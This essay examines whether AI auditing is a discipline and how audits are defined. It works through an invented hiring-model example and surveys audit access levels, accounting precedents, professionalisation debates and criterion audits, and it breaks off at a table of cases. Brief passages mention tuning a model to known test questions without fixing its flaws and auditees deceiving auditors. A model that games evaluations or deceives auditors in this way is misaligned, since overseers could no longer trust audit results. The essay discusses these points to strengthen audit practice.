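# Is AI auditing a scientific discipline, and how can an audit be formalised?

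## What is an AI audit, and who carries one out?

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that other people can use. The term covers a wide range of work. A researcher can audit a public website by sending it queries and recording the responses, while a team of auditors can work inside a company, reading board minutes, interviewing staff and studying a model that may never be released to the public.

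*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives a similar definition: a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines set in advance. Most other definitions imply the same five parts: a target, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and an intended user.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a software company sells a model that scores job applications, and applicants who score above a cut-off get an interview. An auditor wants to know whether men and women get interviews at different rates. The company and its figures are invented, but the situation is fairly ordinary. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

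The auditor has to choose the target. It could be the model alone, the model as one employer has set it up, or that employer's whole hiring process. Audits of these targets could produce different results, because an employer can move the cut-off and a recruiter can overrule the model. If the auditor chooses the model with the cut-off that the software company recommends, the software company is the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines.

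The auditor can use the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) as a criterion. Under that rule, if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the difference generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Now the evidence. Suppose the auditor obtains the outcomes for 1,000 real applicants, half of them men and half women. The model selected 200 of the men and 140 of the women, so the selection rates are 40 per cent and 28 per cent. Dividing the lower by the higher gives

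0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70,

which is below 0.80. The women's rate would have had to reach 32 per cent, or 160 women, to meet the rule. The amount of evidence matters too. With only 50 applicants in each group, 20 selected men and 14 selected women give the same ratio of 0.70, but a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance roughly one time in five even if both sexes had the same chance of selection.

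The auditor can conclude that this model, at this cut-off and on these applicants, falls short of the four-fifths rule. This does not establish that the model discriminates unlawfully. The cause of the gap is still unknown, and the National Law Review explains that, under the federal guidelines, an employer can try to defend a selection procedure with an adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

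Finally, somebody has to rely on the result, such as an employer deciding whether to buy the model, a regulator, or a rejected applicant. They do not all need the same report. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, and overall selection rates are not much help with that.

The criterion in this example is also unstable. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, violate the Constitution. Under those guidelines, employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda that summer projected a final rescission of its interpretive guidelines on employee selection in November 2026, effective January 2027, without changing how other agencies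 apply them. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio is still 0.70, which is less than four-fifths, but an employer or a regulator may be able to do less with it. A report stating only that a model "passed" or "failed", without naming the criterion, would be hard to interpret after the criterion changed.

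### Audit, assurance and evaluation

Assurance is a wider term than audit. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of people who do this work for a living, adopts the British government's definition of AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Assurance includes audits, impact assessments, which consider how a system will affect people before it is deployed, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to draw out harmful outputs. It also includes formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish that a system meets its requirements. The paper notes that people often use "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms, but the distinction is worth keeping because a company can buy plenty of assurance without anyone independent judging it against a criterion.

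Evaluation (measuring how a system behaves) is narrower than auditing. Computing the 0.70 is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone independent compares the number with the four-fifths rule and reports the result to people who will rely on it. Casper and colleagues, however, define audits as a kind of structured evaluation.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also define verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. If the software company states that it removed applicants' names before training the model, checking the training files for names is verification. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover both evaluation and verification, and treat an audit as a particularly systematic kind of assessment.

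### Who carries out the audit

Groves and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products or practices. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a contract with the company. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company; a government might have appointed the auditor, for example. For the hiring model, the three auditors could be the software company's own audit team, a consultancy it hires, and a group of academics working without its permission.

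The line between second-party and third-party audits is not always clear. Brundage and colleagues call their proposal third-party auditing, yet they write of terms of engagement between auditor and company, and they treat payment by the auditee as a risk to manage. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and people who move between auditing and industry to observe cooling-off periods. They also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Under the stricter definition, much of this would be second-party work. The looser definition, in which a third party is any body independent of the auditee, is probably more practical, but readers of the audit also need to know who paid for it.

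First-party auditors work for the company they audit, which is a problem for their independence. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) quote a software engineering standard that defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance", but describe audits by a company's own employees. Presumably they mean independence from the team that built the product. Employees can see training data and intermediate models that the company would withhold from outsiders as trade secrets, and they can recommend abandoning a product before its release. However, Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

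External auditors include professional firms, researchers and journalists. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. The European Union's AI Act assigns audits of certain high-risk systems to "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate to check whether a product conforms to the law.

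### What the auditor can see

An auditor's findings depend heavily on access. Casper and colleagues take the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and add their own category, outside-the-box access.

| Access | What it allows | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choosing inputs and observing outputs | Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name |
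| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information as well, such as output probabilities | Seeing the score behind each decision, including gaps that the cut-off hides |
| White-box | Seeing weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tuning the model | Looking inside the model for a feature that stands in for sex |
| Outside-the-box | Reading training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Finding out whether the model learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men |

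Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three levels, since an auditor can have the documents without the weights, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not.

The paired applications in the black-box row test whether the name changes the decision, but the four-fifths rule compares selection rates among real applicants. A model could treat both applications in every pair the same and still select women at 70 per cent of the men's rate, for instance because it marks down employment gaps and more of the women have them. To apply the rule, the auditor needs applicant records as well as a way to query the model, so the access an audit requires depends partly on its criterion.

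*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the ability to query a system, is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying yields concrete evidence about that system, works whatever the model's inner design, and lets the auditor try inputs that have not yet come up in use. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but think rigorous audits need more access. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries alone cannot show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

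These positions are compatible, since one concerns the minimum access an auditor can work with and the other concerns the access a demanding audit needs. The main objection to deeper access is that secrets may leak. Casper and colleagues suggest de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They also want auditors to state what access they had. This seems the least a reader should expect, because a clean result from an auditor who could only send queries is weaker evidence than the same result from one who could inspect the model's internals.

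### From housing tests to whole companies

One important line of AI auditing grew out of the "audit study" rather than financial accounting. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed this kind of field experiment in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later applied it to hiring by sending employers equivalent fictitious résumés that differed only in a cue such as the name, with "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others. Because researchers assign the names at random, they can attribute a difference in replies to the name. In the best-known study of this kind, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

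In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. They opened with the case of SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the country used. Agents noticed that SABRE often listed an American Airlines flight first, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to give its flights this preference. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

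Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing code would work for modern platforms, because no single line would reveal illegal discrimination and the harm might come only from the code and its data in combination. They therefore described five audit designs. An auditor can read the code, survey users, collect results automatically with a script ("scraping"), run fake accounts ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people as testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because automated access risked breaking US computer crime law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) gives a similar list of six methods for regulators, who may have legal powers that academics lack. It adds that a technical audit needs to be supplemented with interviews and documents.

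The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An audit of a platform's algorithm targets one named company, which has strong reasons to resist. Sandvig and colleagues expected such audits to be adversarial, closer to investigative reporting than to a survey.

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a framework for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. It has five stages. The auditors first establish what the product is for and whom it might harm (scoping), then work out who built which part and how it could fail (mapping). They collect the documentation, or have the engineers write it where it is missing (artifact collection). They then test the system (testing) and weigh the results against the company's declared ethical principles (reflection). Using the company's own principles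 as criteria is a weakness, because it lets the company choose the standard it is judged by. Raji and colleagues defend this choice as a starting point in the absence of more formal and universal standards.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues widened the target of an audit again, to whole companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They argue that tests of a single model miss much of the risk. For example, thieves may steal a model's weights, or a company may use a dangerous system internally and never release it. They call it an abstraction error to treat one component as though it stood for the whole. For the hiring model, an audit at this scale would cover who can change the cut-off, whether the company tests again after an update, and what it does with complaints.

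They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they outline research that could change this.

A randomised experiment on landlords and an inspection of a company's security and governance are both called audits, but their methods have little in common. One question is therefore whether AI auditing is a discipline with its own problems and methods, or a collection of older disciplines applied to a new object. The other is whether anyone can define an audit exactly. The working definition does not specify how many applicants the auditor needs to calculate the ratio of 0.70, or how much that ratio shows about the model in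 use if the software company supplied a different one for the test.

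## Who says AI auditing is a discipline, and by what test?

People who call AI auditing a discipline may mean that it is a science, an academic discipline or a profession. A science produces explanations that people can test against observation and abandon when they fail. An academic discipline is a field that universities teach and extend, with or without experiments. A profession is a kind of occupation, and Groves and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Harold Wilensky, write that an occupation gains authority by grounding its expertise in specialised knowledge, working to formal standards and earning public confidence. In the process, it usually acquires full-time practitioners, associations, training, a code of conduct and some form of licensing.

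A field can be a profession, an academic discipline or a science without being all three. Law is a profession and an academic discipline, but few people would call it a science. Pure mathematics is an academic discipline but not a licensed profession.

Five tests help to place AI auditing:

1. The field has an object of its own, a subject that no older field already treats as its main business.
2. Its members share definitions, so that two people asked to audit the same hiring model would understand the same job.
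3. Its methods have known error rates. Someone can say how often a method clears a faulty system and how often it condemns a sound one.
4. Other people can reproduce its findings and build on them.
5. It has its own training and its own venues, such as degrees, journals and conferences.

No authority set these tests, and a slightly different list would be defensible. How much each test matters depends on the kind of field. A science needs error rates and reproducible findings, while a profession can rely largely on shared definitions and training. History is an academic discipline without error rates.

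Error rates are probably the hardest to supply. In the hiring example, the one-in-five chance of a misleading gap in the smaller sample is an error rate for one calculation. It doesn't include the chance that the whole audit goes wrong because the applicants were unusual, the company supplied a different version of the model, or the four-fifths rule missed the real problem.

### The precedent of accounting

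Financial auditors had licences, firms and clients long before anyone proposed a theory of auditing. The accounting scholars Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf tried to provide one in *The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961). They started from postulates, which are assumptions that nobody can verify directly but that serve as a basis for reasoning. Later knowledge may overturn them. *The Postulate Systems of Auditing in the Evolution of the American Thought* (Almeida, 2015) lists their eight postulates, and the right-hand column below applies them to the hiring model.

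| Postulate (1961) | Applied to the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Financial statements and data are verifiable | Selection rates are too, if the auditor can get applicant records |
| Auditor and management have no necessary conflict of interest | Doubtful if the company needs a clean report to sell the model |
| The information supplied is free from collusion and other unusual irregularities | False if the company prepares a special version for the test |
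| Satisfactory internal control eliminates the probability of irregularities | A well-documented model can still be biased |
| Consistent use of accepted accounting principles gives a fair picture | No equally accepted principles exist for AI |
| What held true in the past will hold in future, absent clear contrary evidence | An update can change the model overnight |
| The auditor acts only as an auditor | False if the same firm also helps to tune the model |
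| Professional status brings matching obligations | AI auditors have no settled professional status |

Mautz and Sharaf relied mostly on the first postulate, from which they derived a theory of evidence, a set of verification procedures, a use for probability theory and some limits on the auditor's responsibility. Several of the other postulates seem doubtful for AI, and some have caused problems in financial auditing too. Almeida points out that the assumption about the future discourages auditors from judging whether a company will survive, which people increasingly expect of them.

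In 1988 another accounting scholar, David Flint, revised the foundations. *Philosophy of Auditing*, an unsigned online summary of both works, lists his seven postulates. For Flint, an audit presupposes that one party owes another an account of its conduct, and that the matter is too remote, complex or important to settle without an audit. The auditor must be independent and free to investigate and report. It must be possible to verify the subject matter with evidence, and to set standards and measure conduct against them. The audited statements must be clear enough for the auditor to say how credible they are. Finally, an audit produces an economic or social benefit.

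Flint's version suits AI better, because it lets an audit examine conduct or performance as well as accounts. The remoteness condition holds for a hiring model, for example, because a rejected applicant cannot inspect it. But the last postulate is that audits do some good, and a sceptic would want an auditor to demonstrate that.

Postulates did not produce much of a science. Hamilton (1978), in *The Role of Auditing Theory in Education and Practice*, quoted Mautz and Sharaf's contention that "there is a theory of auditing" and asked what had come of it. He knew of no empirical test that had directly used their ideas, or those of a second major work from 1972, to support its hypotheses; researchers instead devised hypotheses case by case. Hamilton wanted a theory that would explain the supply of and demand for auditors and predict, for example, what happens when the penalties for a bad audit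 change. Decades later, Almeida found that American auditing textbooks rarely mentioned Mautz and Sharaf directly, although the same problems ran through them.

In *Is Accounting an Academic Discipline?*, Demski (2007), himself an accounting scholar, answered no. He argued that accounting courses had become training for a first job, whereas a dictionary definition of "academic" excludes mainly vocational studies. His ten symptoms included students learning little of their subject's history and foundations, practitioners having too much say over the curriculum, and few researchers being really familiar with how their data came about.

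Demski also complained that accounting scholars almost entirely neglected an auditor's "portfolio" of errors. Mistakes about single accounts add up to mistakes about a client, and then about a whole list of clients, year after year. An AI auditor who has cleared 50 hiring models has a portfolio too, and it would be useful to know how many of the 50 were faulty.

Demski also objected to accountants ranking information by general qualities such as relevance and reliability. He cited Blackwell's theorem, a result in the economics of information, which implies that one source is better than another for every purpose only if the second is statistically equivalent to the first with noise added. An AI auditor with full white-box access can run every query that a black-box auditor can, so white-box access is at least as informative whatever the question. But paired applications and real applicants'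 records are different sources, and neither is a noisy copy of the other, so which is better depends on what the user of the audit has to decide.

In a companion paper, also titled *Is Accounting an Academic Discipline?*, Fellingham (2007) used a different test. He argued that research and teaching are inseparable in a true academic discipline, and that accounting emphasised the vocational side of both. He still considered accounting an important job.

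By 2007 accounting had doctoral programmes, journals and a licensing exam, so it passed the test of training and venues about as fully as a field can. Demski still judged that it was not an academic discipline, and he regarded its training and journals as part of the trouble. He presented this as a personal opinion and added that accounting could and should become one. Even so, the case is a reason not to treat new certificates and conferences as proof that AI auditing has intellectual content of its own. It also suggests that a field's status and its usefulness are separate questions, since investors went on using audited accounts whatever professors thought of accounting research.

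### A new discipline or an old profession

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a 2026 essay from an organisation that promotes independent AI assurance, argues for a new discipline on the basis of three properties of AI systems. They are non-deterministic, so the same input can give different outputs and an auditor can conclude little from one test. They are opaque, so an auditor often cannot trace how a model reached an answer. They are also increasingly autonomous, so an auditor of an agent that processes insurance claims has to judge a whole chain of decisions, including how the agent handles unexpected events partway through.

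Auditors often have to invent the test as well as run it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes a client in the car industry that worried about an AI system distracting drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her team had to work out how to measure distraction. Fathom concludes that evaluating AI draws on software testing, statistics and traditional auditing but cannot be reduced to any of them.

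This is a good argument that AI auditing has its own object of study, but perhaps not a decisive one, because statisticians have long studied processes that give a different result each time, and safety engineers have long studied chains of events. On the other tests, Fathom's own evidence counts against AI auditing being a discipline. Chowdhury reports that she has to help the client define "good" on every job because clear standards are missing. If two firms each define "good" with their own clients, nobody can compare their numbers, and a third firm cannot build on either.

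Shea Brown, head of the audit firm BABL AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that the assurance profession has been answering questions about independence, evidence and credible reports for decades. Its rules include ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance about matters other than past financial information. Brown sees AI as one more subject for that profession. Environmental auditing, cybersecurity assurance and sustainability reporting all needed new methods, and the profession adapted to each.

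Brown's main evidence is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000, an assurance standard, and large accounting firms could handle the procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that were largely missing.

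That sentence can support either side. Brown says the profession still lacks suitable criteria for AI, guidance on how many outputs to sample, and enough people with both audit and technical skills. Whether an AI audit is right depends largely on these things, and someone could reasonably call the study of them a discipline. Fathom accepts that the institutions of older professions, such as accreditation and independence rules, transfer well, and it quotes Brown at length. So the two disagree less than it first appears. If the missing methods are common to most AI systems and of little use elsewhere, Fathom's description will fit better. If each sector writes its own criteria, and hospitals and banks can learn little from each other, AI auditing will look more like a set of specialisms within existing assurance.

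The gap can also be seen as mostly a problem of measurement. Fathom treats measurement science as the foundation for everything else the field needs, and admits that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure what matters. Groves and colleagues similarly point to the social sciences, which have experience measuring concepts that are hard to quantify. On this view, the scientific work is to establish, for example, construct validity (whether a test measures the property it is said to measure). Auditors then apply the results, much as doctors apply biology.

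This description of AI auditing offers a clearer route to error rates and reproducible findings than any of the others. But even a perfect measurement of the ratio in the hiring example, 0.70, could not establish whether that ratio is acceptable. Nor would it make the auditor independent or guarantee that the company handed over the model it really uses. An audit needs all three, so measurement science could be the scientific core of AI auditing but not all of it.

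### A profession in the making, and who sells it

Some auditors would rather establish AI auditing as a profession first and develop its body of knowledge afterwards. *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), which the cybersecurity and compliance firm A-LIGN hosts on its website, came out of a two-day workshop that June. The participants call themselves representatives of "an emerging profession" and commit to, among other things, defining competences and ethical principles, aligning audits with international standards and involving affected communities. Their first joint task is to design and test "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses of AI.

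The participants acknowledged that AI auditing in 2025 had inconsistent terminology, undefined scope, missing professional standards, little agreement on qualifications, and no consensus on methods, metrics or procedures. In terms of the five tests, they were conceding that it lacked shared definitions and methods. Their best argument is that professions usually form before they have these. Fathom notes that financial auditing built up its standards, licences and oversight over decades, often after scandals such as Enron. An organised group can write a code of conduct or agree on terms long before it has a theory, and agreed terms would make research easier to compare. The risk is that licensing gives weak methods undeserved authority.

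In *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) envisage a new industry, "Auditing and Assurance of Algorithms", and describe a new area of research and practice. They argue that businesses will need formal assurance that their algorithms are legal, ethical and safe, much as they need financial audits, because governments are legislating and companies have suffered public failures. Amazon, for example, scrapped a recruiting tool after it showed bias against women. The industry already exists. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance goods and services in the UK, of which about 80 specialise in it. But demand for assurance doesn't show that audits are accurate, because people could want and pay for assurance even if the audits were inaccurate.

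Many of the people who make these arguments sell audits or related services. Brown's firm audits AI systems and certifies auditors, and it lobbied for the European rules that he presents as a proof of concept. Chowdhury's company sells evaluations. Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at A-LIGN, leads the working group that wrote the body of knowledge for the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Fathom's essay relies on interviews with all three. A recognised profession would bring them business, as would a rule requiring AI audits to follow a standard they already use. They may still be right, and some of what they report reflects badly on their own industry. Brown told Fathom that clients cannot really tell who is able to do the work. Sullivan said that auditing paid for by the client will always look less than impartial.

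Financial auditors have also argued about whom they are responsible to when the audited company pays them. In *Toward a Philosophy of Auditing*, Mautz (1972) concluded that an auditor's first loyalty is to the shareholders, who own the company and can elect or at least ratify the auditor. Auditors also have lesser duties to creditors, potential investors and the general public. He rejected both the traditional answer, that auditors are responsible to the company's management, and a newer slogan that the public is their only client. His solution does not carry over easily to AI, because the people with most at stake in the hiring model are the applicants, who own no part of the software company and have no vote on its auditor.

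### The charge of ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, doubted that the spread of auditing was a sign of knowledge. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described how audits had moved from company accounts into hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors there often checked an organisation's own control systems instead of the quality of its work, and organisations rearranged themselves to give auditors something to check. These audits, which Power called rituals of verification, produced reassurance, but it was often unclear whether they produced much else.

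Some people who work in AI assurance have a worry similar to Power's, though he was not writing about AI. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, some of whom feared that poor standards would reduce assurance to "a symbolic compliance exercise". Several criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because it often requires only that a process exists. One auditor said a company could comply with some of its criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount. Interviewees also criticised New York City's bias audit law, which prescribes a ratio of selection rates but does not account for a system's accuracy. A model that picked applicants by coin toss would tend to score well on such an audit, given enough applicants. Others defended the law as an incomplete first step that at least made audits normal.

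The charge of ritual is partly testable. Suppose auditors give clean reports to faulty systems as often as to sound ones:

P(clean report | faulty system) = P(clean report | sound system).

A reader then learns nothing about the system from a clean report, however professional the auditor. If the left-hand side is much smaller than the right, the report is informative. Measured error rates could show which of these is the case, but a code of conduct or a university degree cannot. Power's critique is therefore a reason to give the error-rate test more weight than the institutional ones.

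### How much researchers and practitioners agree

Academic researchers have published many studies under the name of algorithm auditing. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and kept 62. He defined an audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior" and sorted the problems into four types: discrimination, distortion of the information people see, exploitation and misjudgement. Fifty of the 62 studies examined discrimination or distortion.

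Bandy also checked whether a second person would sort the studies in the same way. On a first sample of 12, the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.42. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders discussed their differences and revised the scheme, and on another 12 studies they agreed perfectly. This is a small but encouraging sign. The categories were not obvious at first, even to people immersed in the subject, but a discussion and a clearer scheme were enough to fix that.

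*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2025) extended the review to 176 studies of online platforms. Fewer than five such audits appeared each year before 2017, and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. In 87 papers, researchers collected results without modelling any particular user; in 48 they imitated users with particular characteristics, and in 32 they recruited real people. Only one study, of open-source news apps, examined code. This looks like a research community with common and fairly settled methods, and its papers appear regularly at established conferences on computing and fairness.

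The same studies are narrow in scope. Google Search was included in 67 of them and the United States in 100. Three-quarters examined English-language content, and none focused on Hindi. Of the 38 studies that considered gender, 32 treated it as binary. Urman and colleagues point out that an algorithm can behave differently in another country even if its code is identical, because it has different content to choose from. Findings about American search results therefore need retesting elsewhere, and in most countries few researchers have done so.

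Both reviews may also make the field look more coherent than it is. Their searches picked up papers that cited a few influential works, including the 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues, so the samples favour papers by people who had read the same things. Urman and colleagues suspect that they missed many evaluations of generative AI because those evaluations use different terms. Bandy's definition also leaves out much of what professionals mean by an audit. It doesn't require criteria set in advance or a user who relies on the conclusion, and it excludes examinations of a product before its launch. Urman and colleagues even include three studies that platforms conducted on themselves.

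Groves and colleagues interviewed fifteen people with direct experience of auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should help to establish whether AI systems, and claims about them, deserve trust. They also agreed on three areas of competence: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. Since hardly anyone has all three in depth, most favoured teams of specialists over generalists.

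The interviewees agreed less about what such a team should do. They named a wide range of methods and disagreed even on what "evaluation" means. One thought that the practices for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, which would make a shared syllabus hard to write and would soon make it out of date. Nearly everyone wanted common standards and some kind of certification, but several proposed that their own organisation provide them. Groves and colleagues concluded that the interviews revealed no coherent set of activities that could be called AI assurance.

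Interviewees disagreed about the word "audit" itself. Those with a background in fields such as finance insisted that it has a specific regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it loosely, while others found it useful for explaining their services to clients. Sullivan also complained to Fathom that people use "AI audit" for two fundamentally different jobs, reviewing a company's governance and testing whether a model treats groups differently.

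## How have professions and researchers defined an audit in words?

In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) distinguishes process-oriented audits, which review a company's governance, from technology-oriented audits, which test its model. Written definitions of an audit differ on which of these types they cover, who may do the work, and who sees the result.

### Six definitions

The American Accounting Association's *A statement of basic auditing concepts* (1973) defines an audit as a systematic process in which someone objectively gathers and weighs evidence about assertions concerning economic actions and events. The auditor determines how closely the assertions match established criteria and reports the results to interested users. MyEducator's *1.5 Audit Defined*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a company that records $15 million owed by its customers. By recording it, the managers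 implicitly claim that the sales were genuine, that the customers still owe the money and that they will probably pay. The auditor tests each claim. The Association's definition mentions objectivity but not independence, and it covers only economic matters.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation pursues its objectives. Management doesn't have to claim anything first, and the criteria can include the organisation's own policies. The independence requirement is fairly weak, because employees can audit their own organisation. In the 2018 edition, ISO asked auditors to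 be independent of the activity under audit "wherever practicable", and accepted that small organisations might not manage it.

ISO also uses the terms first-, second- and third-party audit differently from Groves and colleagues, who consider whether the auditor has a contract with the company. ISO calls an audit first-party if it is done on the company's own behalf, even by an outsider. A second-party audit is done by a customer or someone else with an interest in the company, and a third-party audit is done by an independent body such as a certifier or regulator. If the software company from the hiring example pays a consultancy to check its model, the audit is first-party under ISO's definition. If it pays a certifier, the audit is third-party. Groves and colleagues would call both audits second-party because the company has a contract with the auditor.

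Mökander defines AI auditing by its purpose and by its method. Its purpose is governance, and regulators, companies and others can use it for their own ends. Its method is a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against standards, regulations or norms set in advance. He describes auditing in general as independent examination, but neither definition of AI auditing includes independence.

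Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, include accountability in their definition of an audit. They define it as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" against "articulated expectations", which must aim, at least implicitly, to inform consequential judgements about the technology. The auditors must be separate from the engineers who built the system but can work for the same company. The expectations can be as loose as a list of AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. The target must be specific, which excludes studies of models that researchers trained only for an experiment. Auditors can sometimes examine a stand-in for the target, as in one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio that examined OpenCV, the open-source software underlying it.

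Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a much narrower concept, the "criterion audit", in which an independent external auditor with formal access determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. The auditee may pay the auditor, under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Finally, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. They include the second part because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" gives a verifier very little to check. The auditor must be a third party with deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want criteria set in advance, but they also want auditors to be free to choose their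 own measures and widen the scope as they go, and these aims conflict to some extent. If auditors pre-registered their questions and measures, writing them down before seeing results, readers could at least see which parts of the audit came later.

| Definition | Independence | Criteria fixed in advance | Non-public access | Aim of accountability | Published conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
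| American Accounting Association | Objectivity only | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Report to interested users |
| ISO | Yes, but employees can qualify | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Mökander | Assumed from auditing in general | Yes | No | One possible aim | No |
| Birhane and colleagues | From the development team | Yes, but they can be vague | No | Yes | No |
| Lam and colleagues | From the company | Yes, and public | Yes | Through compliance or assurance | Yes, at least in part |
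| Brundage and colleagues | From the company | Yes, with room to add | Yes | Secondary to assurance | Public summary |

### The criterion audit, step by step

Lam and colleagues worked out criteria for New York City's bias audit law and have used their framework in audits under it. A system has to meet all 14 main criteria: eight on disparate impact, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The company tests the system and the auditor checks the testing, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. They also allow direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the model, and they accept that this may guard better against rubber-stamping. An indirect audit of the hiring model would go as follows.

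1. **Scoping.** The auditor interviews staff or sends a questionnaire to find out what the tool is and how employers use it.
2. **Documents.** The company submits evidence for each criterion. It defines the tool, the data, the groups and what counts as a positive outcome, and reports the ratio of 0.70 with a test of statistical significance. (The gap of 12 percentage points is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.) It also shows who is answerable for bias, what that person has done about it, and which risks the company has assessed. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
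3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff recompute the 0.70 or by reading communication logs, and then reaches a final opinion.
4. **Report.** The auditor publishes whether the tool met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors first.
5. **Certification.** The company receives a certificate stating whether the tool passed or failed.

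The hiring model could pass. One criterion requires the company to disclose its impact ratios, but none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.70 can meet them as well as one with a ratio of 0.95. This follows the law, which requires disclosure of the ratios. The certificate therefore doesn't show an employer that the tool selects men and women at similar rates.

A company could also obey the law and fail the audit. The law requires only the disparate impact analysis, and Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they think numbers alone miss a lot of bias. In their example, a risk assessment finds that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. A ratio that counts everyone the model selected would then measure the wrong outcome, and the auditor should know that. But a company that fails only a governance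 criterion has still obeyed the city's law, which is awkward for an audit meant to measure compliance.

The criteria are also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. They are supposed to let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion, but one of them is whether the company has evaluated its risks appropriately. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have to make such judgement calls and that little training exists for them.

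### Three cases

Three more examples, all about the hiring model, show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a newspaper submits paired applications without the company's permission and publishes what it finds. In the second, employees from outside the development team spend two weeks trying to make the model score people unfairly, and report to the head of product. In the third, a certifier paid by the company confirms that the company has the procedures ISO 42001 requires for managing AI. The table ignores the accountants' restriction to economic matters and Brundage and colleagues' restriction to frontier developers, which would otherwise rule out every example.

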